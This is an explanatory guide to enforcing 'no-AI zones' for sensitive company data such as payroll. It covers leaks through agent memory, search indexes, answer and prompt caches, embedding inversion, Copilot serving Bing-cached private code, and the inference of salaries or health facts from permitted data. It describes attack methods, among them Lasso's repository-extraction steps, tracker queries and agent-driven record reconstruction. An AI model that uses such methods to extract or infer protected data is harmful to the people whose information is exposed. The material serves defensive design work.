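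Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) covers four newer families of open models and finds that 3% to 49% of replies contain protected information in the reasoning alone. An instruction not to repeat personal data again made no significant difference. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of conversations between agents, finds that reasoning models disclose more than comparable models without reasoning, and that leaks increase as conversations get longer.

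A model can't repeat a salary that never entered its context, so reasoning text is mainly a risk with agents that the company lets into the zone. If the payroll agent's logs go to a general folder, a support agent looking there for the cause of an error could read the salaries. The logs therefore belong in the zone too.

### Labels that outputs inherit

The label rule could also cover derived text if that text inherited its source's label. In many cases, content that Microsoft 365 Copilot creates from labelled sources does inherit their label. If the sources have different labels, the new content gets the one with the highest priority. For example, a budget that Copilot writes from an Internal plan and a Confidential email is labelled Confidential.

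An inherited label replaces a lower one, even one that a person chose, but never a higher one. Microsoft says Copilot does not add the text if it can't apply the label, for instance because the destination is read-only. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) reports that since July, whole files that Copilot generates have also inherited labels, and that the user gets a notice when no label can be applied.

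Label inheritance adds little where Copilot is already barred from documents with a given label, because Copilot cannot summarise a document it cannot read. It is more useful where one agent is allowed to read payroll data and others are not. It also helps if a company later decides to exclude a label, since the summaries Copilot has already written from documents with that label will have it too.

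The gap is larger in the budget meeting, because someone said the salary aloud. As of April 2026, Microsoft's documentation stated that Copilot did not recognise labels protecting Teams meetings and chats, so a summary could not inherit them. Microsoft's *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts* (2026) then announced a partial remedy, planned for general release in June, that lets transcripts, recordings and meeting notes in Loop, Microsoft's shared workspace, take the meeting's label. The setting is off by default and works only if someone has labelled the meeting. If the organiser called the budget meeting "Q1 planning" and left it unlabelled, the setting would not protect it.

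The same documentation lists other places where labels get lost:

- Messages and pages do not inherit the label of the team or site that contains them. Copilot can summarise a channel in a Confidential team without showing any label.
- Copilot Chat does not recognise labels on data that comes from outside Microsoft 365 through plugins and connectors.
- A DLP policy cannot stop Channel Agent, an assistant for Teams channels, from summarising labelled files. Channel Agent checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of everyone else in the channel. It warns that person of the risk, and administrators can turn it off.

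A company that builds its own agents has to set its own rule for labeling their output. Microsoft warns developers that without an explicit requirement, each team will choose labels separately and the results will be inconsistent.

Inheritance also restricts too much. A single salary makes an entire budget Confidential, so an agent barred from that label can't use the rent or software costs in the same document. Tracking the source of each piece of information might avoid this, but it requires more than document labels. No system of inheritance helps when a person reads a number and types it into a new email.

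### Separate memory for each zone

The junior designer learned the salary because the agent used one memory for everyone. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes attaching to each memory entry a list of the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The software loads an entry only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list:

V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

V(C) is the set of people in conversation C, and Aud(m) is the audience recorded for memory entry m. The budget note's audience is the owner, the office manager and the design manager, so the software leaves the note out when the junior designer asks about a freelancer. If the software can't tell who is in the conversation, it loads only public entries.

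Some products already separate memory by user, which is simpler, but Liu points out that one person belongs to several groups. With this approach, a note from the design manager's private conversation could appear when the manager consults the agent in front of the whole team.

Liu's check runs before the model receives anything. A filter on the answer would act too late, after the model had read the salary. The check also stops entries planted by an attacker from reaching anyone outside the conversation where the attacker introduced them.

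In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden entry reached the agent's context. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from how the rule works and does not measure resistance to real attacks. The rule is hard to apply to summaries that combine several conversations, because they don't record which fact came from which audience. Liu's system withholds these summaries from everyone except the agent's owner, which is safe but keeps useful material from other people.

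The rule protects information from people, so it does not create a no-AI zone by itself. When the design manager asks about the budget alone, the agent still reads the salary. To keep payroll data out of general work, the company would also have to separate memory by task, so that notes from a payroll task load only in other payroll tasks.

Software should enforce that separation. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents shared by several users in 265 workplace scenarios. In one arrangement, each agent had a private memory and access to a common one, and the model had to decide what to store in each. Even the strongest models did not reliably keep information to the users allowed to see it, and saved memory made this problem worse. Memory also made the agents better at using only information suited to the task, so turning it off would lose that benefit.

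### Expiry and deletion

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten note can expose sensitive information. If the agent had deleted its budget notes after two weeks, the salary would have been gone before the junior designer asked. Expiry works less well when the agent keeps reusing a note, because each new summary may copy the information with a later expiry date. The company can prevent this by giving each copy the same expiry date as its source.

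Deletion on request is harder. If the office manager deletes her email, the meeting summary and the memory entry remain, and she may not know that either exists. The software can find them only if each is linked to its source. Liu's design keeps such links, though Liu makes no claims about deletion.

There is little evidence on how well current products delete memories. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for evaluating agent memory, notes that few benchmarks test whether users can see, correct or delete what an agent has stored. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, finds that privacy research has focused on demonstrating leaks rather than enforcing limits. Many security tests also clear the agent's context between tasks. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that these tests cannot detect information carried from one task to the next.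 An administrator who deletes a payroll note should therefore check that it is gone by asking the agent about it in a new conversation.

### Passing on only the fields a task needs

When one agent delegates work to another, it can send a few named fields instead of a written summary. For example, if an employee has a medical appointment from 10 to 11, a scheduling agent can arrange a meeting around it using only the busy time, without the reason.

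*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called AgentSandbox. A permanent agent holds the user's information and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent that starts with no personal data, and a component called the data minimiser gives it only what the task requires. The system discards the temporary agent when the task ends, so any malicious instructions it picked up should disappear too.

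Wang and colleagues tested a related idea, attaching a list of permitted audiences to every fact in a handoff. Leaks fell to 0 of 48 for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, and the agents still completed their tasks. But the researchers had prepared the lists from correct answers. When they made 30% of the entries wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked in 11 cases and DeepSeek in 15. Deleting forbidden phrases from the handoff worked less well, because the agents sometimes disclosed the same information in other words.

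In most of these designs, a model chooses the fields after reading everything. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, imagine an agent that gives a senior manager the full figures from a financial report and a junior analyst only an overview. That may protect the figures from the analyst, but the agent has read them all. For a no-AI zone, an ordinary program with a fixed list of fields is a better choice. It could tell the design manager's agent that the budget has room for a freelancer without giving any agent the senior designer's salary.

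## How does excluded information return through search indexes and caches?

Search indexes and caches store copies of information, so they can expose excluded material without anyone retyping or summarising it. Many of these copies were made before the zone was set up. When the owner of the 20-person company bars the agent from the payroll folder, the index still contains last week's copies of the folder's contents.

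### How an assistant finds a document

Software builds the index before anyone asks a question, and the assistant then searches it:

1. The software splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long.
2. It adds the words in each passage to a keyword index.
3. It runs each passage through an embedding model, which produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. One of OpenAI's models produces 1,536 numbers.
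4. When someone asks a question, the software turns the question into an embedding too. It looks for passages with similar embeddings and passages that contain the same words.
5. It puts the text of the best matches into the model's context, and the model writes an answer.

A common measure of how close two embeddings a and b are is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as their meanings diverge.

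The passages come from the index and not from the payroll folder, so a deny rule on the folder has nothing to block. Other copies can cause the same problem:

| Copy | How a salary gets there | Why it can outlast the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | The software indexed payroll before the zone existed | The index may take hours or days to update |
| Recent-file list | The office manager edited the salary spreadsheet this morning | Search may treat recent files as an exception |
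| Stored answers | The office manager asked about pay last month | The software can reuse the answer without a new search |
| Outside search engine | Someone briefly published the file | The company doesn't control the copy |
| Backup | The company backs up its index every night | Restoring the backup brings deleted entries back |

### Hiding a site with Restricted Content Discovery

Restricted Content Discovery, Microsoft's setting for hiding a SharePoint site from Copilot, also hides the site from organisation-wide search. It doesn't change permissions, so an office manager with access to the payroll site can still open and use it.

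Restricted Content Discovery doesn't fully work until SharePoint has reindexed every file on the site. *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works*, from the independent guide Office 365 for IT Pros, explains that turning the setting on changes a site property, which triggers the reindexing. Each file's new index entry includes a flag that makes Copilot ignore the file. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, this can take more than a week for a site with over 500,000 items. A small payroll site should be much quicker, but Microsoft gives no figure, and the wait also depends on how many other sites are updating.

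The files stay in the index because other software needs them there, including automatic labelling and eDiscovery, which finds documents for legal cases. The DLP policies for Copilot work in much the same way. The payroll data is therefore still in the index, and its protection depends on Copilot acting on the flag.

Microsoft says that Copilot can still summarise a document the user has open in Word, and that the setting doesn't affect searches within the site. Administrators can't apply the setting to OneDrive, so it won't hide a salary spreadsheet that the office manager keeps there. It also hides the site from searches that people run elsewhere, which a no-AI zone doesn't require. Microsoft warns that overusing the setting can make Copilot's answers incomplete or inaccurate.

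### Recently used files

Until 2026, search and Copilot could still show hidden files to anyone who had recently viewed, edited or shared them. They could find the files through the lists Office keeps of each user's recent files.

On 14 July Microsoft (2026) announced that it would close this gap automatically for every site with the setting on. It expected to finish in late July, but on 4 August it moved the date to late September. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* reported that deployment had begun. Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed that it finished, so an administrator should test the fix by editing a harmless file on a hidden site and then asking Copilot about it.

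Office 365 for IT Pros calls the gap a corner case and doesn't expect the change to have a dramatic effect. That is probably right for the setting's original purpose of stopping people from stumbling on files they didn't know they could open. The gap was much more serious for a no-AI zone. The office manager edits the payroll spreadsheet every month, so it would often have been on her list, and she is the person most likely to ask about pay.

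### The older allowlist

Restricted Content Discovery is a blocklist, whereas Microsoft's earlier control, Restricted SharePoint Search, is an allowlist. An administrator names up to 100 sites, and organisation-wide search and Copilot leave out the rest. However, Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* says users can still find files from sites they visit often, files that colleagues shared with them directly, and files they have viewed, edited or created. These exceptions cover up to 2,000 recent items per user, which could include a small company's whole payroll folder.

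| | Restricted SharePoint Search | Restricted Content Discovery |
|---|---|---|
| A new site | Hidden until an administrator adds it, apart from the exceptions | Visible until an administrator hides it |
| Time to take effect | Within an hour | Depends on the number of files, and can exceed a week |
| Recently used files | Still appear | Should no longer appear after the 2026 update |

According to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026), organisations have been unable to turn on the allowlist since 31 July 2026, and it will stop working after 31 January 2027. Microsoft will not convert existing allowlists into the newer setting. If a company does nothing, Copilot may start finding content on sites that the allowlist used to exclude, even if no one has changed a permission.

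### Can someone recover text from embeddings?

Some organisations store embeddings instead of text because they assume nobody can turn the numbers back into words. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested this assumption on three embedding models. In the tests, the attacker has stolen some embeddings and knows which model produced them, but has never seen the original text.

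They trained one model to guess the text from its embedding. A second model then compared the embedding of the guess with the stolen one and revised the guess, up to five times. They tried this on 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The table shows how often the attack recovered the whole text, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
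|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Training the two models for the OpenAI attack took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, which a small group could manage. Morris and colleagues, who invented the method, had recovered 92% of 32-token texts in 2023 (a token is a word or part of a word), though under different conditions.

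These rates don't show how much payroll data an attacker could recover. The health texts were requests to an AI, not medical records, and many may have been easy to guess because they began with phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers. Index passages are also usually much longer than 80 characters, which probably makes exact recovery harder.

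A company should protect embeddings as carefully as the text they came from. Deleting the text of a payslip but keeping its embedding does not reliably delete the payslip, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the text from the embedding. Many indexes also store the text beside the embedding, where a thief can read it directly.

### Private code that Copilot could still read

An outside search engine can keep a copy that the organisation cannot delete. In August 2024, researchers at Lasso, which sells security tools for AI, found that one of the company's private code repositories on GitHub was still in the index of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, because it had briefly been public by mistake. ChatGPT sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but returned none of its contents. Microsoft Copilot returned data from it, apparently from a page that Bing had cached.

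Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes how the researchers then looked for other cases:

1. They used a public archive of GitHub activity to list repositories belonging to organisations that had been public at any point in 2024.
2. They tried to open each one. A "not found" error meant that the owner had deleted it or made it private.
3. They searched Bing for the missing repositories and extracted any cached pages.
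4. They scanned those pages for passwords, keys and the names of internal software packages.

They extracted data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM, PayPal and Microsoft. The pages contained more than 300 private keys, tokens and other secrets, and named more than 100 internal packages that an attacker could imitate by publishing malicious software under the same name.

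The figures are for repositories that Bing had cached. Lasso describes testing Copilot on only a few of them, so Copilot might not have returned all 20,580. All the repositories had once been public, so anyone could have copied them then. But a company that had corrected its mistake within minutes would reasonably have thought the exposure was over.

Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated it low severity and called the caching behaviour acceptable, but removed the links to cached pages from Bing and closed the web address that served them. Lasso wrote in its post that this took two weeks, but in its press release it dated the change to January 2025 (Lasso, 2025).

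The fix kept people from opening the cached pages but left them available to Copilot, which is the reverse of a no-AI zone. On 14 January 2025, after the fix, the researchers asked Copilot about a hacking tool that GitHub had taken down, and Copilot returned the tool's code.

No setting inside the 20-person company would have helped once Bing had the page. The company could ask Bing to remove the page, but it should replace any exposed password or key immediately. Replacing a password or key makes every old copy useless, but the company has no similar remedy for an exposed salary.

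### One person's answer served to another

Some companies store an AI's answers and reuse them when someone asks a similar question, which saves the cost of running the model again. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these caches work. The software turns the new question into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions. If the best match scores above a threshold (0.8 by default in the open-source program GPTCache), the user gets the stored answer.

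Suppose the 20-person company shares one answer cache. Before the owner created the zone, the office manager asked, "What does our senior designer earn?" The agent found the figure using the manager's permissions, and the software stored the answer. A month after the owner excludes payroll, the junior designer asks, "How much is the senior designer paid?" The two questions might score 0.93 for similarity, so the software returns "$61,000" without searching any files, and it never checks the junior designer's permissions or the new exclusion.

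Keeping a separate cache for each person would prevent this but remove much of the saving. Wu and colleagues point out that one person rarely asks the same thing repeatedly, so most of the benefit comes from sharing answers between users.

Traefik's *Semantic Cache* describes a cache that sits between an application and its AI model. By default, each caller has a separate cache, and the software skips the cache if it can't identify the caller. One setting makes all callers share a cache. Stored answers never expire unless an administrator sets a lifetime. Microsoft's setup guide for a similar cache in its Azure cloud service gives an example with a 60-second lifetime and a separate cache for each subscription. If the office agent makes all its requests through one subscription, the 20 employees still share a cache.

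Even a separate cache for each person doesn't enforce a no-AI zone. If the office manager repeats her question after the owner has excluded payroll, the software can return the answer it saved earlier. That answer becomes part of the conversation, so the model will probably read it when she asks her next question.

### Detecting other people's prompts from response times

AI providers also cache some of the calculations a model makes when it reads a prompt. If a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the calculations for that text, so the response starts sooner, though the model still writes a new answer. If customers share the cache, a fast response can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text.

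*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers timed 250 requests like the second one and compared them with 250 requests whose prompts nobody had sent before. If the first group was faster by more than chance could explain, the provider was caching prompts.

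The researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, though only for an embedding model. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out.

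An attacker can use this to confirm a guess, but reading an unknown prompt is much harder. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct prompts one token at a time, because a single wrong token ends the match and each attempt adds the attacker's own text to the cache. They thought the attacks that succeeded in earlier simulations were unlikely to work on real services. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) treats the threat as more serious, citing three attacks that reconstructed every prompt they targeted. It traces all three to caches that identify an entry only by its text, and proposes tying each entry to the authenticated user who created it. *Mirage* (2026) likewise calls preventing cache reuse between customers the most direct defence, though some systems try to keep some of the speed gained from caching by sharing only entries that don't look sensitive.

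The large providers now keep different customers' prompt caches apart:

| Provider | Who can share a prompt cache | How long entries last |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in one organisation | Up to 24 hours |
| Anthropic's *Prompt caching* | Users in one organisation, or one workspace on some platforms | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour, with deletion soon after |
| Microsoft's Azure | Users in one subscription | Up to an hour after last use, or longer with extended retention |

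Some risk remains between coworkers. If the payroll agent always sends the same long form with only the salary changed, an employee who knows the form and can use the same account could try different salaries and watch for a fast response. Gu and colleagues mention such templates as an easier target. To prevent this probing, OpenAI lets developers assign each user a separate cache key, and a company using Anthropic's own service can give the payroll agent its own workspace.

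Prompt caching should be a low priority for most small companies. OpenAI's recent models cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, and an attacker has to reproduce the start of the prompt exactly. OpenAI offers no way to clear the cache manually, so entries may remain for a day after the owner creates a zone. However, an agent can't get a salary from those entries unless it already has it, because its request must contain the same text.

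### How long the exposure lasts

Suppose the company's index refreshes every night at 2 a.m., each refresh removes newly excluded files, and the software keeps answers for 24 hours.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 10 a.m. | The owner excludes the payroll folder, but the index still contains it |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | The office manager asks about overtime pay, and the agent answers from the old index |
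| Tuesday, 2 a.m. | The index refreshes and drops the payroll files |
| Tuesday, 4 p.m. | Someone asks a similar question and receives Monday's stored answer |
| Tuesday, 5 p.m. | The stored answer expires |

The index exposes payroll for 16 hours and the stored answer extends that to 31. In general:

Longest exposure = time between index refreshes + lifetime of stored answers

With these settings, the maximum exposure is 24 + 24 = 48 hours. That would happen if the owner excluded the folder just after one refresh and somebody asked about pay just before the next. Refreshing the index every hour would cut the maximum to 25 hours, 24 of which would come from the lifetime of stored answers. If stored answers never expire, the exposure has no fixed end.

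### Closing the gap

The most effective remedy is to check access when the agent answers. Just before a passage enters the context, the search tool checks with the file store whether this agent may read the source now, and drops the passage if it may not. An old index can still find a payslip, but the payslip's text doesn't reach the model. In the example, the agent would lose access to payroll at 10 a.m. on Monday, so there would be no answer to store at 5 p.m. Microsoft is applying a similar idea to people's permissions. It announced in July that search results would follow Restricted Access Control, a setting that limits a site to particular groups (Microsoft, 2026).

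Stored answers need the same check. The software can record which files each answer came from and check those files again before reusing the answer. If it has no record of the files, it should discard the answer and run a new search.

Checking at indexing time is still worthwhile, because data that never enters the index can't leak through a faulty check later or a stolen copy of the index. But legal searches and automatic labelling may need the payroll files in an index. A company could keep one index for those purposes and another for the agent, though it would then have to run both.

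A separate answer cache for each permission group is a reasonable compromise between one shared cache and 20 personal ones. At this company, the owner and the office manager could share a cache for payroll questions, and everyone could share another for general ones. Only an agent that the owner has let into the zone should be able to use the payroll cache. The software must determine the group from the user's login, because a caller could name a different group in the request. The documentation for Apache APISIX, a program that manages traffic to AI services, warns about this and recommends testing that a second customer who sends the same question does not get the first customer's stored answer.

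The owner should also delete existing copies when creating the zone, and the order matters. If the owner clears the index while the indexing software can still read the payroll folder, the next refresh puts everything back. The owner should therefore:

1. Block both the agent and its indexing software from the folder.
2. Delete the folder's passages and embeddings from the agent's index.
3. Clear stored answers, or all of them if the software can't tell which ones used payroll.
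4. Delete related notes in the agent's memory.

Restoring an old backup can undo the exclusion. If the company restores last month's index after a disk failure, the payroll passages return, and the old settings may too. Whoever restores the index should apply the exclusion again before reconnecting the agent.

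## Can an agent work out what it is not allowed to read?

An agent can often work out a fact in an excluded record from data it is allowed to read. This can happen even when the barrier is working, because the agent never requests the record. If the agent finds a salary in a summary or an old index, the company can find and delete that copy, but an inferred salary may not exist anywhere outside payroll until the agent calculates it.

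### One salary from two averages

Suppose the 20-person company keeps its agent out of payroll, but its quarterly reports to staff give the headcount and the average pay. In March, 19 employees earned an average of $59,000. One person joined in April, nobody else's pay changed, and the June report gives an average of $60,000 for 20 employees. The agent can turn each average back into a total and subtract:

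20 × $60,000 = $1,200,000

19 × $59,000 = $1,121,000

Newcomer's pay = $1,200,000 − $1,121,000 = $79,000

Anyone with both reports could do this by hand if they thought of it, but with an agent, the junior designer only has to ask what the new hire earns.

The result is correct only if nobody else's pay changed. If the other 19 employees had received raises totalling $10,000, the newcomer would earn $69,000, but the agent might still answer $79,000. Colleagues could resent the newcomer just as much over a wrong figure.

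### Why refusing questions about small groups did not work

Database researchers were already studying this problem in the 1970s. The obvious defence was to refuse any question about a group below a minimum size. In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed why this fails, using an invented university college with 12 employees. One of them, Dodd, is the only female computer science professor. If the database refuses questions about fewer than two people, nobody can ask for the total pay of female computer science professors. But a questioner can ask for two larger totals:

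- All five women earn $90,000.
- The four women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000.

The difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000. Very large groups cause the same problem, because the total for all 12 employees minus the total for everyone except Dodd also gives her salary. The researchers therefore assumed a stricter rule, under which the database refuses queries about groups smaller than k or larger than n − k, where n is the number of records.

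They then showed that a questioner can get round even this rule with a single ordinary group, which they called a general tracker. Any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members works. If C is a group too small for the database to answer about, then:

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone)

In the example, T is the group of men. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, and the women, including Dodd, earn $90,000. Adding these totals counts Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the $194,000 that all 12 employees earn leaves the $15,000 that Dodd earns. The same tracker works for anyone else in the database.

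Raising the minimum group size doesn't help much. In a company of 20 with a minimum of five, any group of exactly 10 people is a general tracker. With a higher minimum, a questioner can often use a pair of groups. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe limits would make the database useless for statistics without securing it. Mathematically, a database can't keep individual records completely secret and also give exact answers about any group the questioner chooses, so better AI models won't remove the problem.

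### Agents that query databases

Some AI agents now write their own database queries. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents would help a user reconstruct protected records from permitted queries. In one test, the user asked a series of questions and combined the answers. In another, the user stated a broad goal, and the agent planned the queries and combined the results. The researchers made 25 attempts of each kind on each system.

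| System | Success when the user combines answers | Success when the agent combines answers |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 4% |
| BigQuery's conversational agent | 12% | 12% |
| Four open-source agents | 8–44% | 20–40% |

The 4% is a single success, so small differences between systems mean little. The attempts could also succeed by exploiting database accounts with wider access than the user's own, so the rates don't measure inference alone. The choice of model did matter. In one open-source agent, attempts in which the agent combined the results succeeded 40% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and between 4% and 8% of the time with three other models.

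### Learning that a record exists

Sometimes the existence of a record is itself confidential. If an agent replies that it can't discuss an employee's disciplinary case, it confirms that the case exists. A file called "Final warning, J. Patel" reveals the warning even if nobody can open it. Copilot can show such a title when it cites a file whose contents it has withheld.

Refusals also reveal information when the agent answers similar questions. Suppose the junior designer asks the agent about the medical records of all 19 colleagues. If the agent finds nothing for 18 of them and refuses to answer about the other, the designer has reason to suspect that this colleague has a medical record the agent isn't allowed to read.

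The absence of a record can be equally revealing. Denning and Schlorer point out in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that a count of zero always discloses something. If the agent reports that nobody in sales has an open disciplinary case, it has disclosed that each member of the sales team has none.

Lahjouji and Colaco point out that the names of a database's tables and columns show what an organisation records about people, and that an agent may reveal these names in its queries or error messages. They add that the scores a search tool uses to rank documents can show whether a particular document is in the index. Attackers have also found out whether a document is in the index by asking an assistant ordinary questions. A company therefore has to hide titles, scores and error messages from the agent, as well as file contents.

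### Guessing personal facts from ordinary text

Language models can infer facts that a writer never states. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested this on real Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess at attributes such as location, income and sex was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do the same work. Anonymising the text did not protect the writers effectively.

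*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) finds that newer models can also connect separate pieces of writing to one person, and so link pseudonymous online accounts to real identities at scale. Each step (summarising, searching and ranking) looks harmless, so the researchers doubt that AI providers could detect the process. An agent with access to everyone's email might be able to identify who wrote a comment in an anonymous staff survey, although the research did not test this.

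An agent that the company allows into a no-AI zone can give other agents the clues they need to work out what is in it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday information about a user, along with three records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The models then handled routine requests that did not require that fact, such as booking a hotel. In one example, the reply asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, which suggests diabetes without mentioning it.

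Another model read only the outgoing message and made up to three guesses. The researchers generated five replies for each case and counted a leak if any of the five gave the fact away. They then subtracted the rate of correct guesses from replies written without the sensitive records. These are the results when the models had instructions not to overshare:

| Model | Reply states the fact | Recipient infers the fact |
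|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

A filter that searches outgoing messages for the word "diabetes" would flag almost nothing from the first three models. Removing the word from the source records doesn't help much either. When Huang and colleagues deleted the names of conditions but kept details such as insulin purchases, the recipient's first guess with GPT-6.1 Sol was right in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% before the deletion.

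### Harmless fragments that reveal a secret together

AgentLeak measured secrets that agents passed on from a file they already had. In other experiments, no single source contains the secret. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent preparing an expense report. It finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. It then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job.

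The researchers built 1,000 such cases, each with two to five fragments that revealed a sensitive conclusion only in combination. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6%. Disclosure rose from 78.7% with two fragments to 93.4% with five. The cases were synthetic and designed to make the inference possible, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would disclose such conclusions in ordinary offices.

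Privacy instructions helped only a little. With reasoning turned on, the best instruction reduced disclosure from 81.4% to 69.8% across four models, but task completion also fell, from 97.9% to 94.2%. Extra training for Qwen3-32B reduced its disclosure from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of cases and lowered completion by 1.4 points.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) divided the fragments among several agents. For example, one agent could match customer numbers to names, another could look up purchases, and a third had insurance claims. An attacker who questioned all three could learn that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, had bought equipment to monitor his heart. The 119 scenarios included harmless combinations as well as sensitive ones, so that a defence could not score well by refusing everything.

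The table shows how often each defence stopped the attacker from learning anything, followed by how often a legitimate questioner got the right answer.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| List of sensitive combinations and a record of past questions | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Reasoning about what the questioner is trying to learn | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
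| Vote among the agents, where one objection blocks the answer | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

With Qwen and Gemini, the attacker in the first row failed about as often as the legitimate questioner, so those models were probably making ordinary mistakes rather than protecting anything. GPT-5 did very well with just a list and a record of past questions, without making legitimate users fail more often. Reasoning about the questioner's aims worked for all three models, but with Gemini it cut the legitimate questioner's success rate from 66% to 53%.

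Voting gave the best balance for Gemini, but the agents share their past questions and answers before they vote. In a no-AI zone, an agent with access to payroll would therefore pass its answers to agents that lack that access. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan in every scenario, so their results are closer to a worst case than to everyday use. All three defending models are now old.

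An agent can also leak private information in fragments through its web searches. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) studied research agents that used private company documents and web searches in the same task. An observer who saw only the searches could often infer private facts, such as a retailer's growth in web traffic. Telling the agents to protect privacy had inconsistent effects, and training them only to do better research made the leaks worse. Training a small model on both goals cut its leak rate from 34.0% to 6.5% and raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 58.1%. Most companies can't retrain the models they use, but they can remove web search from any agent that reads payroll data.

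### Excluding related data as well

The most direct remedy is to extend the zone to everything that could reveal its contents. This quickly takes away useful information. Suppose the company reports total pay by department:

| Department | Total pay |
|---|---|
| Design | $480,000 |
| Sales | $390,000 |
| Operations | $250,000 |
| Finance | $80,000 |
| Company | $1,200,000 |

Only one person works in finance. Hiding the finance figure isn't enough, because the agent can subtract the other departments' figures from the company total. The owner must also hide either the company total or another department's figure, though the managers need those numbers for their budgets.

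This is hardest for small companies. Drawing on 27 databases, Denning and Schlorer estimated that a table of counts had about a 1% risk of singling somebody out when its groups averaged 17 people. A company of 20 that kept to that average could publish only company-wide figures, which were enough to work out the newcomer's salary.

Excluding fragments is harder still, because the agent may need them. In the cases Qiao and colleagues built, every source containing a fragment also contained something the task required. Giving the agent only selected fields might still let it finish the task, but someone would have to foresee which details combine to reveal a secret.

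### Adding noise to totals and averages

Small errors in published averages can hide an individual salary well, because the subtraction magnifies them. If the company rounds both averages to the nearest $1,000, each could be wrong by up to $500. The calculated salary could then be wrong by up to:

20 × $500 + 19 × $500 = $19,500

The newcomer might earn anything from $59,500 to $98,500, while each published average is still within 1% of the true figure. For a quarterly report to staff, keeping the salary this uncertain is well worth the small loss of accuracy.

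If the software adds fresh random noise to every answer, a questioner can repeat the question 100 times and average the results, which cuts the typical error to a tenth. The software should therefore give the same answer every time for the same group.

Differential privacy is a formal version of this remedy. It adds enough noise that including or removing any one person barely changes the likely answers. The noise distorts averages much more for small groups than for large ones. With a salary cap of $150,000 and a common strength of protection (ε = 1), the typical error in an average would be $150,000 ÷ 20 = $7,500 for this company, but only $75 for a company of 2,000. Each further answer reveals a little more, and Lahjouji and Colaco list tracking the total revealed over an agent's whole session as an unsolved problem.

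An agent that does the bookkeeping needs exact figures, because accounts that have to balance can't use figures with noise added. Noise also has no obvious equivalent for text, such as a request for a fridge.

### Limiting the number of questions

A limit on the number of questions would have to be very low, because two averages were enough to find the newcomer's salary. Two employees could also get around it by asking one question each and comparing answers. If the averages are in ordinary documents, the agent can read both without querying a database.

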